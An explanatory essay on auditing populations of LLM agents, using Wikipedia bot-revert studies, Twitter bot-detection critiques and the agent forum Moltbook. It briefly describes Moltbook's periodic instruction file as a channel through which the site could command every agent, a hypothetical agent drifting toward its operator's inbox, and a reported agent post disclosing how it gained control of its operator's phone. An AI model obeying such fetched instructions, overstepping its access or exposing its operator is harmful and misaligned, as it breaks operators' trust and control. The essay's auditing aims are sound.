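# What Wikipedia and Twitter Bots Teach About Auditing Populations of LLM Agents

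## What were these bots, and what does an audit of LLM agents look for?

A bot is a program that acts through an account without a person triggering each action. Bots were greeting newcomers to chat channels by 1993, and they have edited Wikipedia since 2002. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that bots wrote 24% of all tweets in 2009. Most of these programs were simple, but large numbers of them worked on the same pages and in the same feeds, and almost everything they did left a trace, such as an edit, a post, a timestamp or a vote. Researchers have used those traces to work out what the bots did to one another and to the people around them.

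The same questions apply to a newer population, LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, run in a program that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and keep notes. Since January 2026, many thousands of these agents have been posting on Moltbook, a forum for agents. They have many different operators, the people or organisations that run them and are responsible for them.

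Testing each agent separately may not show how the population will behave. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups of people and machines, argue that the behaviour of the whole cannot be deduced from that of its parts, even when the parts are unintelligent. Stock-trading programs are one of their cases. Most react in similar ways to the same public news, so their trades are more alike than human traders' are. They worsened the fall in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, though they did not start it, and each program may well have been doing what its owner wanted. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) make much the same case in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, with trading systems and Wikipedia's bots among their examples.

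### Labelled bots and hidden ones

A Wikipedia bot is a script that repeatedly does a narrow task. Bots undo vandalism, check spelling, look for copyright violations and link articles to their counterparts in other languages. Most follow fixed rules, such as matching a pattern of text, and only some use machine learning. Each runs from an approved account. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the account's name should make clear that a program is editing. In 2014 bots made about 15% of the edits across all language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots were usually fewer than one in a thousand editors in the decade to 2010. In some small languages they made more than half the edits.

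Twitter (now X) had no such approval system, and its bots were more varied. Some were openly bots, such as @congressedits, which launched in 2014 and tweeted changes made to Wikipedia articles from the US Congress's computer network. Others, called social bots, posed as people, typically to inflate someone's follower count, spread a message or sell something. An operator could run many social bots at once to fake a grassroots movement, a practice known as astroturfing.

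Estimates in the 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues put bots at 9–15% of Twitter users. That range is uncertain because any count depends on the definition of a bot. According to the review, no clear line separates covert bots from hacked accounts, accounts that staff manage, people who automate part of their activity, or false identities that one person runs by hand.

Twitter's bots also rarely interacted with each other. In one dataset that the review describes, 2% of interactions were from bot to bot, 19% from bot to human and 76% between humans. So the Twitter research is mostly about how bots act on people, and Wikipedia is a better source on how bots interact with each other.

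### LLM agents and Moltbook

A spelling bot given the same page twice will do the same thing both times. An LLM agent takes in free text, chooses among many possible actions and carries notes forward, so what it reads one day can change what it does days later. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) write in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that an agent's posts on Moltbook depend on the operator's instructions, the context the agent has built up from earlier exchanges, and whatever it comes across while browsing. Wikipedia's bots are mostly open-source, so an auditor can predict fairly well what a bot will do by reading its code. Predicting what an LLM agent will do is harder because the auditor would also need to know what it will read, including text that other agents have not written yet.

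The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts, reply to comments, and vote posts up or down. They can also follow one another and collect "karma" from the votes they receive. People are only supposed to watch, but it is disputed how many of the posts were written by people.

Most of the agents use OpenClaw, free software that runs on the operator's own device and connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The operator sends the agent a link to a file of instructions. The agent follows them, registers an account and sends back a claim link, and the operator confirms ownership with a tweet.

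After that, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, the program prompts the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of login) to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a set phrase and the turn ends. Moltbook's joining instructions add an entry to that checklist: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch another file from Moltbook's website and follow it.

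Willison saw a security problem in this, since whoever controls the website can instruct every agent that obeys the file. It is also a problem for auditors, because a thousand agents that start doing the same thing on the same afternoon may have coordinated with each other or may just have fetched the same file.

Moltbook's size depends on whether one counts registered agents or active ones. It reported more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week of opening. De Marzo and colleagues found that 184,909 agents, about 12% of that figure, had posted or commented by 6 October 2026. These agents had produced 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of agents active each week peaked at nearly 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold.

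Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Meta did not disclose the price and that Schlicht and the co-founder Ben Parr were to join its Superintelligence Labs. Meta seems to have wanted the link between agent and owner. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta's Vishal Shah on a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Meta told existing users they could stay temporarily. Seven months later the forum still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, though only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

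### Collusion, drift and harmful norms

An auditor of a population of agents examines records of what the agents did and judges whether the group behaves as the people who depend on it would want. The auditor looks mainly for collusion, drift and harmful norms.

Coordination means accounts acting together more than independent accounts would. Much of it is welcome, as when bots divide up the repair of broken links. It becomes collusion when some agents coordinate toward a goal that harms the group, or the people, they are meant to serve. Pricing programs, for example, can collude to charge shoppers more than they would pay in a competitive market. Tsvetkova and colleagues report in their review that in simulations, programs that learn by trial and error which price earns most have settled on anti-competitive prices without exchanging messages. Studies of petrol stations and online shops support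 this finding. Because there are no messages to search, an auditor would have to compare the programs' prices with those that independent sellers would have charged.

Drift is a gradual change in agents' behavior that nobody chose. OpenClaw lets an operator tell the agent to rewrite its own checklist whenever it is out of date. Suppose an agent does this every week, after an hour on Moltbook. Each revision is small and looks sensible, but three months later the checklist begins with Moltbook and ends with the operator's inbox, which the agent was set up to watch. An auditor who checked the agent on any one day would see nothing odd, so auditors need a long record of the same agent. Such records are often missing on Moltbook. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied the forum's first twelve days and found that the median account was visibly active for less than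 two and a half minutes.

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a population follow and expect of one another. Willison reproduces a post in which an agent explains how it gained remote control of its operator's phone, and gives the operator's first name and the phone's model. One such post is an indiscretion, but this openness would become a harmful norm if agents came to expect it of each other and voted down accounts that kept their operators' affairs private. How agents responded to the discreet accounts would be as much evidence of the norm as the number of indiscreet posts.

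### Who can see what

How much of this an auditor can check depends on access. An outsider has only public traces, and some sites publish far more than others. Wikipedia makes nearly everything public. Tsvetkova and colleagues studied reverts, which are edits that return a page to an earlier version, undoing the edits made since. They had every edit in 13 language editions over ten years, with its author, its time and any earlier edit it undid.

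Moltbook publishes much less. Price and colleagues could collect vote totals but not the names of the voters, and at most 100 comments per post. They could not see accounts that registered but stayed silent. They also concluded that public traces alone are not enough to determine how much of the activity came from human prompting. Later crawls recovered more of the comments, but De Marzo and colleagues still excluded posts with 100 or more comments from their analysis of how discussions branch, because they could not guarantee complete records. Those posts make up 0.49% of the total but hold about 62% of all comments. A campaign to push a post up the rankings would presumably aim for that part of the forum.

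The platform has more data than outsiders do. Meta can presumably look up which account cast each vote, and when and from what network address each account logged in, which is often enough to connect accounts that look unrelated from outside. But an OpenClaw agent runs on its operator's device, so the platform receives the finished post but not the instruction behind it.

A developer has the deepest access. Researchers who build an entire population for an experiment can read every prompt, the text each model receives. If they also have the model itself, they can inspect its internals, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. No single party has this much access to Moltbook. OpenClaw keeps transcripts of an agent's sessions and can show the model's written reasoning if the operator turns that on, but these records stay with the operator. The internals of a commercial model stay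 with the company that trained it. To get developer-level access to the whole forum, an auditor would need thousands of operators and several AI companies to cooperate.

### What a flag is worth

Whatever access auditors have, they flag some agents and pass others. How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the property being tested for, and on how often the test produces a false positive by flagging an agent that lacks the property.

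If 10% of 10,000 accounts are bots, which is within the range for Twitter, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people will flag 900 bots and 900 people, so half its flags are false. If only 1% of the accounts are bots, the same detector will flag 90 bots and 990 people, so more than nine in ten flags are false. In general, the chance that a flag is right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of real cases the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent cases it flags. Nobody knows the base rate of collusion among LLM agents. If it is low, most of a detector's flags could still be false in the field, even if its laboratory results are excellent.

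An auditor also needs a null model, a statement of what the data would look like if nothing suspicious were going on. Price and colleagues used a standard one when they looked for clusters among Moltbook's agents. They drew a tie between two agents that had posted in the same submolt, and gave small submolts more weight than large ones. If agents *i* and *j* have total tie weights *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, and the ties in the whole network have total weight *W*, then the expected weight of the tie between *i* and *j* under random mixing is *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ / 2*W*. To calculate modularity, they subtracted the expected weight from the actual weight for each pair of agents in the same cluster, added up the differences, and divided the sum by 2*W*.

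Among the 100 best-connected agents, this gave five clusters and a modularity of 0.39. Zero would mean no more clustering than the null model predicts, but even a random network scores somewhat above zero because the software searches for the highest-scoring split. One tight cluster consisted of 14 accounts, all promoting the cryptocurrency Nano. Random mixing is a poor explanation for that cluster. One operator with 14 accounts would produce it, but so might 14 separate operators who all liked Nano, and comparison with the null model can't distinguish between the two.

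Choosing between them requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of the right answer, against which an auditor can score a detector. Experimenters have it when they plant the colluders themselves, but it is mostly missing on Moltbook. On Wikipedia, account labels establish whether a bot made an edit. They don't record whether two bots that keep undoing each other's edits are in conflict, so Tsvetkova and colleagues had to infer that from the reverts.

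## Did Wikipedia's bots really fight each other?

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, published in a journal in February 2017, Tsvetkova and colleagues argued that Wikipedia's bots often undid one another's work, sometimes for years, even though their builders all wanted a better encyclopedia. That November, two other researchers published a larger study and concluded that almost all of the supposed fights were routine upkeep. Both teams used Wikipedia's public edit histories and largely agreed about what the bots had done, but they disagreed about what it means when one bot undoes another's edit. An auditor who counts clashes between LLM agents will also have to decide what those clashes mean.

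### How the first team counted

The first team's records covered 13 language editions from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 to a date in 2010 or 2011 that varied by language. To find reverts, the team computed a hash of each version of each article, which is a short code calculated from the text that is the same for identical texts. If a version had the same hash as an earlier one, the team counted the edit that produced it as a revert.

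To find the bots, they collected account names containing some spelling of "bot" and added the accounts on Wikipedia's own list of active bots. That gave 6,627 suspected bots. After checking the accounts' user pages, they kept 1,549, each matched to an owner. They treated several bots with one owner as a single bot and ignored cases where a bot reverted itself or its owner.

For every pair of editors, they then plotted a line over time that starts at zero, rises one step whenever editor *i* reverts editor *j*, and falls one step whenever *j* reverts *i*. Three numbers describe its shape. Latency is the average base-10 logarithm of the seconds between successive reverts, so a typical gap of two minutes scores about 2.1 and a gap of a month about 6.4. Imbalance is |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ), where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the numbers of reverts each side made. Reciprocity is the number of turning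 points, where the next revert comes from the other side, divided by the maximum possible, *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ − 1.

Suppose two bots make six reverts between them. If they strictly alternate, imbalance is 0 and all five possible turning points occur, so reciprocity is 1. If one bot makes all six, imbalance is 1 and reciprocity is 0. If one makes three and then the other makes three, imbalance is 0, but only one of the five possible turning points occurs, so reciprocity is 0.2.

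The team used these three numbers to group all pairs with more than five reverts by k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups so that similar cases fall together. They settled on four groups: fast and unbalanced, slow and unbalanced, somewhat balanced, and well balanced. One standard check supported that number, but another indicated that the data did not cluster well at all. They reported this and used the groups only as a convenient way to compare bots with people and one language with another.

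On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over ten years, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times each. Reverts between bots were typically about a month apart, while those between people were typically two minutes, a day or a year apart. Two bots also tended to revert each other, whereas a person who reverted someone else was usually not reverted in return. The number of reverts between bots kept rising over the decade, and the share of bot pairs that reverted each other did not fall, so the researchers inferred that bot owners had not become quicker at spotting conflicts.

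The counts of 105 and 3 reverts are easy to misread because bots edit far more than people do. The paper notes that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Portuguese bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots and German bots 24, but this difference, the most striking between languages, also disappeared after adjusting for how much more the Portuguese bots edited.

"Even Good Bots Fight" traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between language editions, perhaps because the editions had slightly different naming rules. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, and the researchers believed this had ended the conflict. They also noted that disagreements were a small part of what the bots did. Even so, they described the bots' interactions as no more predictable or efficient than people's, and attributed this to bot owners having no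 formal way to coordinate.

Little of this caution reached the public. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), said the English bots reverted at three times the human rate. The figures were 105 for bots and 3 for people, a ratio of 35, and per edit the bots reverted less than people did. The Guardian's *Study reveals bot-on-bot editing wars raging on Wikipedia's pages* (2017) described silent wars. *Wikipedia Vandalism Prevention Bot Loop*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harm from AI, attributes the conflict to bots that remove vandalism, though the paper had attributed it to the link bots. Yasseri and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the paper, also drew large lessons from it. In the interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and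 Sutcliffe, 2017), Floridi concluded that even good mechanisms do not ensure a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration.

### Xqbot, DarknessBot and a hyphen

The Guardian's main example was two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, which had "fought" over 3,629 articles in 2009 and 2010. Xqbot had undone more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits, and DarknessBot had undone more than 1,700 of Xqbot's.

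Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, looked up what the two bots had been doing. Stuart Geiger was an ethnographer at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aaron Halfaker was a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Both had volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years, which made them good at interpreting its records but also gave them some stake in its reputation. They published their code and data so others could check their work.

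Both bots repaired double redirects. A redirect is a page with no text of its own that sends the reader to an article under another title. When someone renames the article, its previous title becomes a redirect too, so a reader who starts from an older redirect has to pass through two of them. Geiger and Halfaker followed one such page, titled "Japan-United States relations" with a hyphen.

1. In July 2008 an editor renamed the article, replacing the hyphen with a dash in line with the style guide. The hyphenated page became a redirect to the new title.
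2. On 15 February 2009 a second editor put a space on each side of the dash. The hyphenated page now led to the unspaced title, which led to the spaced one.
3. Less than five hours later Xqbot found this double redirect and pointed the hyphenated page straight at the spaced title.
4. Later that year a third editor took the spaces out again, also citing the style guide. The hyphenated page now led to the spaced title, which led to the unspaced one, so DarknessBot pointed it straight at the unspaced title.

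After the fourth step, the hyphenated page had exactly the same text as before Xqbot's edit. The hashes match, so the method counts this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. The same kind of revert happened on another 24 redirects within minutes. Yet both bots were running the same published code for the same purpose, and if they had arrived in the opposite order, each would have made the other's edit. Only the editors might have disagreed, and they may just have followed a style guide that changed.

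The Guardian's numbers fit this account. Some 3,700 reverts over 3,629 articles is little more than one per article, so on nearly all of those pages one bot reverted the other only once. The first team, however, measured each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia. With about 2,000 reverts one way and 1,700 the other, this pair's imbalance is roughly 0.08, which looks like a long and evenly matched feud. Two bots that clean up after the same indecisive editors will produce that score even if they never respond to each other's edits.

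Links between languages caused reverts in a similar way. Until 2013, each article's text contained a hidden list of links to its counterparts in other languages. If someone renamed an article on English Wikipedia, bots had to correct the list in every other edition that had the article. If someone then restored the old name, the bots corrected the lists again, and each edition gained a revert. The first team noticed that the articles with the most reverts between bots, such as those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, tended to be the same in different languages, while people's disputes were mostly about local subjects. These link corrections may explain why the bots' reverts overlapped across languages.

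The largest event of this kind came after the first team's data ended. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a program called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. These were the hidden language links, which had become redundant because Wikidata, the new central database, now held each set of links once for all the editions. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had proposed the removal beforehand, and Wikipedia's bot reviewers had approved it. Geiger and Halfaker begin their paper by telling the story as a catastrophe, in which a rogue bot wipes out years of work and nobody stops it, and then retell it with this context. The first team's method would have counted the removal as conflict.

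### Sorting half a million reverts

A handful of cases can't show how common fights were, so Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset. It covers seven language editions of Wikipedia (English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) up to the end of 2016. They identified 6,522 current and former bot accounts from Wikipedia's records of bot status and from lists that editors keep, which include bots whose names do not contain "bot".

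They found 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, of which 561,936 were on articles. The others were on discussion pages, administrators' queues and similar places, and many of those were handovers between bots. For example, 54,946 reverts were on one page of the English Wikipedia where bots report suspected vandals to administrators, and another bot clears each report once an administrator has dealt with it.

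They began with two measures that don't depend on the content of an edit. One was the delay before a revert, which had a median of 62 days for articles and 138 days on English Wikipedia. A bot that reverts an edit after five minutes may well be in a conflict, but one that reverts a year-old edit is more likely to be applying a rule that has changed since the edit was made.

Geiger and Halfaker also measured whether the reverted bot ever reverted back on the same page. In 93.9% of cases it did not. Another 4.5% of the reverts were part of a single exchange, with one revert each way, and 1.48% were part of longer sequences. This result and the first team's finding that bots reciprocate a great deal can both be true, because the first team counted a reply anywhere in the encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker counted only replies on the same page.

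These figures suggested that most reverts were harmless, but didn't show what the bots were doing in them. To find out, the two researchers used trace ethnography, which means reading logged records as an experienced member of the community would. Starting from a single revert, they read the diff, which compares the page before and after the change, and the edit summary, the short note that an editor or a bot leaves with each change. Then they looked at the two bots' other activity, what their operators had applied for permission to do, complaints on the discussion pages, and the rules at the time. They chose cases from the extremes and the middle of both measures, as well as some they already knew. They checked each other's readings and asked other Wikipedians about some of them.

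Nobody could read half a million reverts this way. But English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative summaries, and a bot tends to use the same words each time it does the same job. Once the researchers knew from their reading what double-redirect repairs looked like, they could write a text pattern that matched the summaries of those repairs and run it over the whole dataset. They then checked a random sample of the matching diffs for each type of work, 1% for the largest types and 100 diffs for the smaller ones, and found some false matches. For example, an early pattern for language-link work also matched bots that mentioned pages in their own language while doing other jobs, so they narrowed it. After each round they read more of the unsorted reverts, found another type and wrote a pattern for it, until they had more than 60 patterns.

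Redirect repairs and language links made up 95.8% of all reverts between bots on articles. On English Wikipedia, redirects accounted for 45% and language links for 49%. Fights that the researchers identified made up 1.39% of the English reverts, and another 1.07% remained unclassified.

They estimate that real conflict made up about 0.5% of the bots' reverts of each other across all seven languages, and no more than 4%. To get the lower figure, they kept only reverts that came within 180 days, between bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. They then removed everything they had classed as routine, which left 3,007 reverts.

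The 0.5% figure is probably a little low. The researchers' percentages imply that about 3,400 English reverts belonged to fights they had already identified, and only 1,722 of those pass the filter. The filter would exclude a bot that cleans up after a faulty one in a single pass, for example, because it makes only one revert on each page. The identified fights alone come to about 0.6% of the total. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not examine other languages as closely as English. They identified no fights in French, Japanese or Portuguese, where 2% to 5% of reverts remained unsorted.

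So the true share is uncertain, but even at 4%, 24 out of every 25 reverts between bots were not fights. Reverts between bots were no more than 1% of the bots' edits to articles, so fights made up at most about four edits in 10,000.

The filter also shows how well an auditor can do using only speed and repetition, without reading the edits. It flagged 30,642 reverts as suspicious because they were fairly quick and repeated between the same two bots on the same page. About 90% of them turned out to be routine work, which the researchers then removed, and most of those were again language links and redirects. When cases worth pursuing are this rare, even a sensible-looking detector raises about nine false alarms for each one.

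### The fights that were real

Geiger and Halfaker borrowed a distinction from research on teams, which separates disagreements about what to do, disagreements about how to do it, and personal conflicts. For example, one bot developer might want to remove images that lack a proper copyright justification while another wants to keep them. Both might want to remove them but define "proper" differently. Or one might be angry and write a bot to undo everything the other has done. All three conflicts would look alike in a table of reverts.

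The conflict that best matches the first paper's description was between Mathbot and FrescoBot, over how to write links. Wikipedia's markup lets editors specify a link's target and, separately, the words to display. FrescoBot deleted the display words when they repeated the target. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, always included them. Every month or two FrescoBot shortened the links, and Mathbot's next daily update lengthened them again. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, until someone raised it on a discussion page and the developer fixed it. The developers had no fundamental disagreement, and readers would have seen the same words either way. But Tsvetkova's team were right that well-meant bots could undo each other's work for years without anyone noticing.

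People did disagree in another dispute involving Mathbot. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a title. Mathematics editors found these links useful for organising their work, but the site's guidelines discouraged them, and other bots kept replacing them. The argument lasted two months and ran to 17,500 words. In the end, Mathbot followed the guidelines in its public lists and kept separate lists for the mathematics editors.

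Sometimes bots reversed each other's edits because people had given them conflicting instructions. In August 2009 Wikipedians decided to file Super Nintendo games under the longer of two category names. An administrator instructed one bot, Cydebot, to move the pages, but forgot to remove an old notice that directed another bot, RussBot, to move them back. The bots kept undoing each other's changes until RussBot's developer spotted the problem and removed the notice.

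The most intense fight in the dataset came from a bug. In July 2016 CyberBot II was supposed to find references with dead links and add links to archived copies, but on 15 pages it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II took it out again. The two bots made 396 reverts, including 41 in four days on the article "Foreign relations of the Central African Republic". The bots' developers agreed completely about what should happen. When several Wikipedians reported the problem, CyberBot II's developer quickly switched the bot off, fixed the bug and posted an explanation.

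CyberBot II left the edit summary "Rescuing 1 sources" while it was removing references. Its developer had written the summary in advance to describe what the bot was supposed to do, and the program attached it whether or not the edit worked as intended. Someone who read only the summaries would have thought CyberBot II was the more helpful of the two bots.

This is a weakness in Geiger and Halfaker's method, since they sorted most of the reverts by their summaries. They knew this, so they also checked samples of diffs. But if a bug had spoiled 50 edits within one of the large types, a 1% sample would have missed all of them about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). CyberBot II stood out because no other pair of bots had reverted each other so many times on one page in so few days, and the diffs then showed which bot was doing the damage.

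Wikipedia keeps the diff of each edit beside its summary, so anyone can compare a bot's summary with what the bot changed. Outsiders can't do this when an agent on Moltbook describes something it did on its operator's computer, because any record stays with the operator. An LLM agent also writes a new description each time, so an auditor can't learn which actions usually go with a stock phrase and then look for exceptions.

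### What happened to the claim

Tsvetkova has since changed her account of the evidence. In a 2024 review, she and her colleagues write that long exchanges of reverts between bots rarely indicate direct conflict. They describe these exchanges as accidental encounters that are mostly productive maintenance or reflect disagreements between the bots' owners, which is very close to what Geiger and Halfaker had found.

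The older version still circulates alongside the newer one. In LSE's *How can we understand AI?* (2024), a piece for general readers, Tsvetkova recalls bots that went back and forth for years but does not mention that most reverts were maintenance. In *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, Yasseri (2024) describes pairs of bots that reverted each other for years and does not cite the replication. The chapter also presents the sevenfold gap between Portuguese and German bots as a sign of how much the environment matters, although the 2017 paper, which Yasseri co-authored, said that the gap disappears after adjusting for activity. In October 2026, Yasseri and colleagues still used Wikipedia's bots as an example of persistent conflict between software agents.

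Some of this may depend on what counts as conflict. Mathbot and FrescoBot did persist for two and a half years, and one such case is enough to show that harmless programs can get stuck. But the 2017 paper also compared how much bots and people disagreed, how that varied by language and whether it was getting worse. Those comparisons require a count of disagreements, and the paper only had a count of restored pages.

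Counting reverts can also miss conflict. Matching hashes identifies only edits that restore a page exactly, so it misses a bot that undoes half of another's change. A page history without reverts doesn't show that everyone agreed, because Wikipedians argued at length over what bots should be allowed to do even when no bot reverted another, as Geiger and Halfaker point out.

A revert also isn't always about the bot whose edit is undone. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, two student researchers, Newcomb and Mangane, examined four busy bots on English Wikipedia over three weeks of January 2019. When people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, 93% of the time they also reverted a person's edit. Typically, someone had added poor material, AnomieBOT had tidied its references, and a second person had then removed all of it. Two of the other bots mostly reverted themselves, because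 they maintained lists that grew and shrank.

The fourth bot, RonBot, did malfunction. On 7 January it began adding footballers to a list of players with no declared position, although most of their articles already gave one. Editors undid many of these changes and reported the bot, and its operator began repairing it two or three days later. Newcomb and Mangane noticed RonBot because people had reverted it so often, and they read 20 of the edits to find out why. They counted an edit as reverted only if the page returned to its earlier state within 24 hours. This rule excluded RonBot's own clean-up over the next two weeks, and it would have excluded nearly all of FrescoBot's corrections to Mathbot's lists.

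## Could researchers tell Twitter's bots from people?

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, Twitter's social bots weren't labeled, so researchers had to infer which accounts were automated. Many relied on one tool, Botometer, to count the bots in arguments over elections, vaccines, migration and many other topics. Critics who read the flagged accounts found that most belonged to people. Botometer's builders accept part of this criticism and reject the rest.

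### How Botometer scored an account

A team at Indiana University released the tool in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It had served over a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues described it in *BotOrNot* (2016). By 2020 it was handling more than half a million requests a day, because anyone could look up an account on its website and researchers could submit long lists of accounts automatically.

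The team used supervised learning, in which software learns to sort new cases from cases that somebody has already sorted.

1. The team collected Twitter accounts with a label, either "bot" or "human". By 2019 it had 57,155 bots and 30,853 people.
2. For each account, the software computed more than 1,000 features, such as the account's age, the gaps between its tweets, the accounts it retweeted and how emotional its wording was.
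3. From these examples the software built a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes/no tests on some of the features, ending in a vote for "bot" or "human". The trees differ because each one learns from a different random sample of the examples.
4. A new account's score was the share of trees that voted "bot". If 70 trees out of 100 did, the score was 0.7, which the website later displayed as 3.5 out of 5.

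Anyone who wanted to count bots then had to pick a threshold, usually 0.5, and treat every account that scored above it as a bot.

The tool's builders acknowledge in their chapter *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) that many users took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot. The score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot, which is not the same as that probability. Version 3 therefore rescaled the scores so that they could be read as probabilities, at least for accounts like those in the training data. It also added a second, more cautious score, which assumed that 15% of all Twitter accounts were bots.

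The tool did well on labelled accounts: an early version gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person about 94% of the time. But the labels were doubtful. The largest group of "bots" were spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010, which the researchers who collected them had called "content polluters" without claiming that they were automated. People had labelled many of the others by eye, and people tend to suspect that accounts they disagree with are bots.

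### Reading the flagged accounts

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) began with accounts whose owners were known. In April 2018, Botometer scored 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter above 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's builders had added these accounts to the training data as examples of people, which would have fixed the problem for Congress but perhaps for nobody else. In May 2019, the tool still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 60.7% of the bots in Botwiki, a catalogue of automated accounts, most of which are openly bots.

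Famous accounts may not be typical, so Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a published study. Using a strict threshold of 0.76, Keller and Klinger had reported in 2019 that the share of social bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers in May 2019 and scored the 521,991 accounts that had ever tweeted. The same threshold classified 270,572 of them, or 51.8%, as bots.

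They saw no sign that the followers had changed much in 20 months, but the tool probably had. Version 3, current by March 2019, used the rescaled scores. Rescaling keeps accounts in the same order but changes their scores, so a cutoff of 0.76 may have divided the list at a very different place in 2019 than in 2017.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the 270,572 accounts by score and examined every 2,500th, 109 in all. They checked when each account tweeted, which apps it tweeted from, what it wrote and how it interacted with other users. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted exactly once, including one belonging to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Many others had been silent for months or years. Six people had sent a tweet through a game app, which typically rewards players for advertising it. A local branch of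 the conservative party often reposted from its Facebook and Instagram pages.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best estimate of the number of social bots following the parties is zero. That is a fair best guess, but a sample of 109 can't rule out a few thousand. If 2.7% of the 270,572 flagged accounts had been bots, or about 7,300, a sample of this size would still have contained none about one time in 20. Gallwitz and Kreil also didn't read any of the accounts that scored below the threshold. Even so, 7,300 is far below the roughly 83,000 that the original study implied. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025), a literature review, still repeats the original study's reported rise from 7.1% to 9.9% as a finding.

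Most teams would not share their lists of bots, but Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines, shared theirs. It had 197,971 accounts that scored above 0.5, about 3.8% of the five million they checked. Gallwitz and Kreil drew 132 of these, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the other 121, 116 showed no sign of automation, including the accounts of a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The remaining five were partly or wholly automated, but none of them was spreading criticism of vaccines. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots that Twitter had removed, only 16 of the 132 accounts, or 12%, were correctly flagged.

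### How the threshold assumes the answer

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting bots this way is circular. Let *x* stand for everything the tool measures about an account, and *p* for the share of all accounts that are bots. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that makes as few errors as possible should answer "bot" only if

*p* × P(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*) × P(*x* | human).

P(*x* | bot) is the probability that a bot would look like this account, and P(*x* | human) is the probability that a person would. Rearranging gives

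P(*x* | bot) / P(*x* | human) > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The left side is the evidence from the account. The right side is the value that the evidence must exceed, and it depends only on how common bots are. If half of all accounts are bots, that value is 1, so the account only has to look slightly more like a bot than like a person. If 15% are bots, it is about 5.7, and if 1% are, it is 99. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to choosing a value of *p*, which is the number the researcher set out to measure. A researcher who expects many bots will set a low threshold and find many.

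The assumption also makes a large difference for individual accounts. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, Botometer's rescaled score is based on the assumption that about half of accounts are bots. An account that scores 0.9 on that scale has features that are nine times as likely in a bot as in a person. Such an account has a 61% chance of being a bot if 15% of accounts are bots, and an 8% chance if 1% are.

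The builders took their 15% from a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active accounts were bots, a range that Tsvetkova and colleagues also give in their review. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that this estimate came from an earlier version of the tool, and that nobody had checked the results by hand. The builders had acknowledged in *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) that nobody knew exactly how many bots there were.

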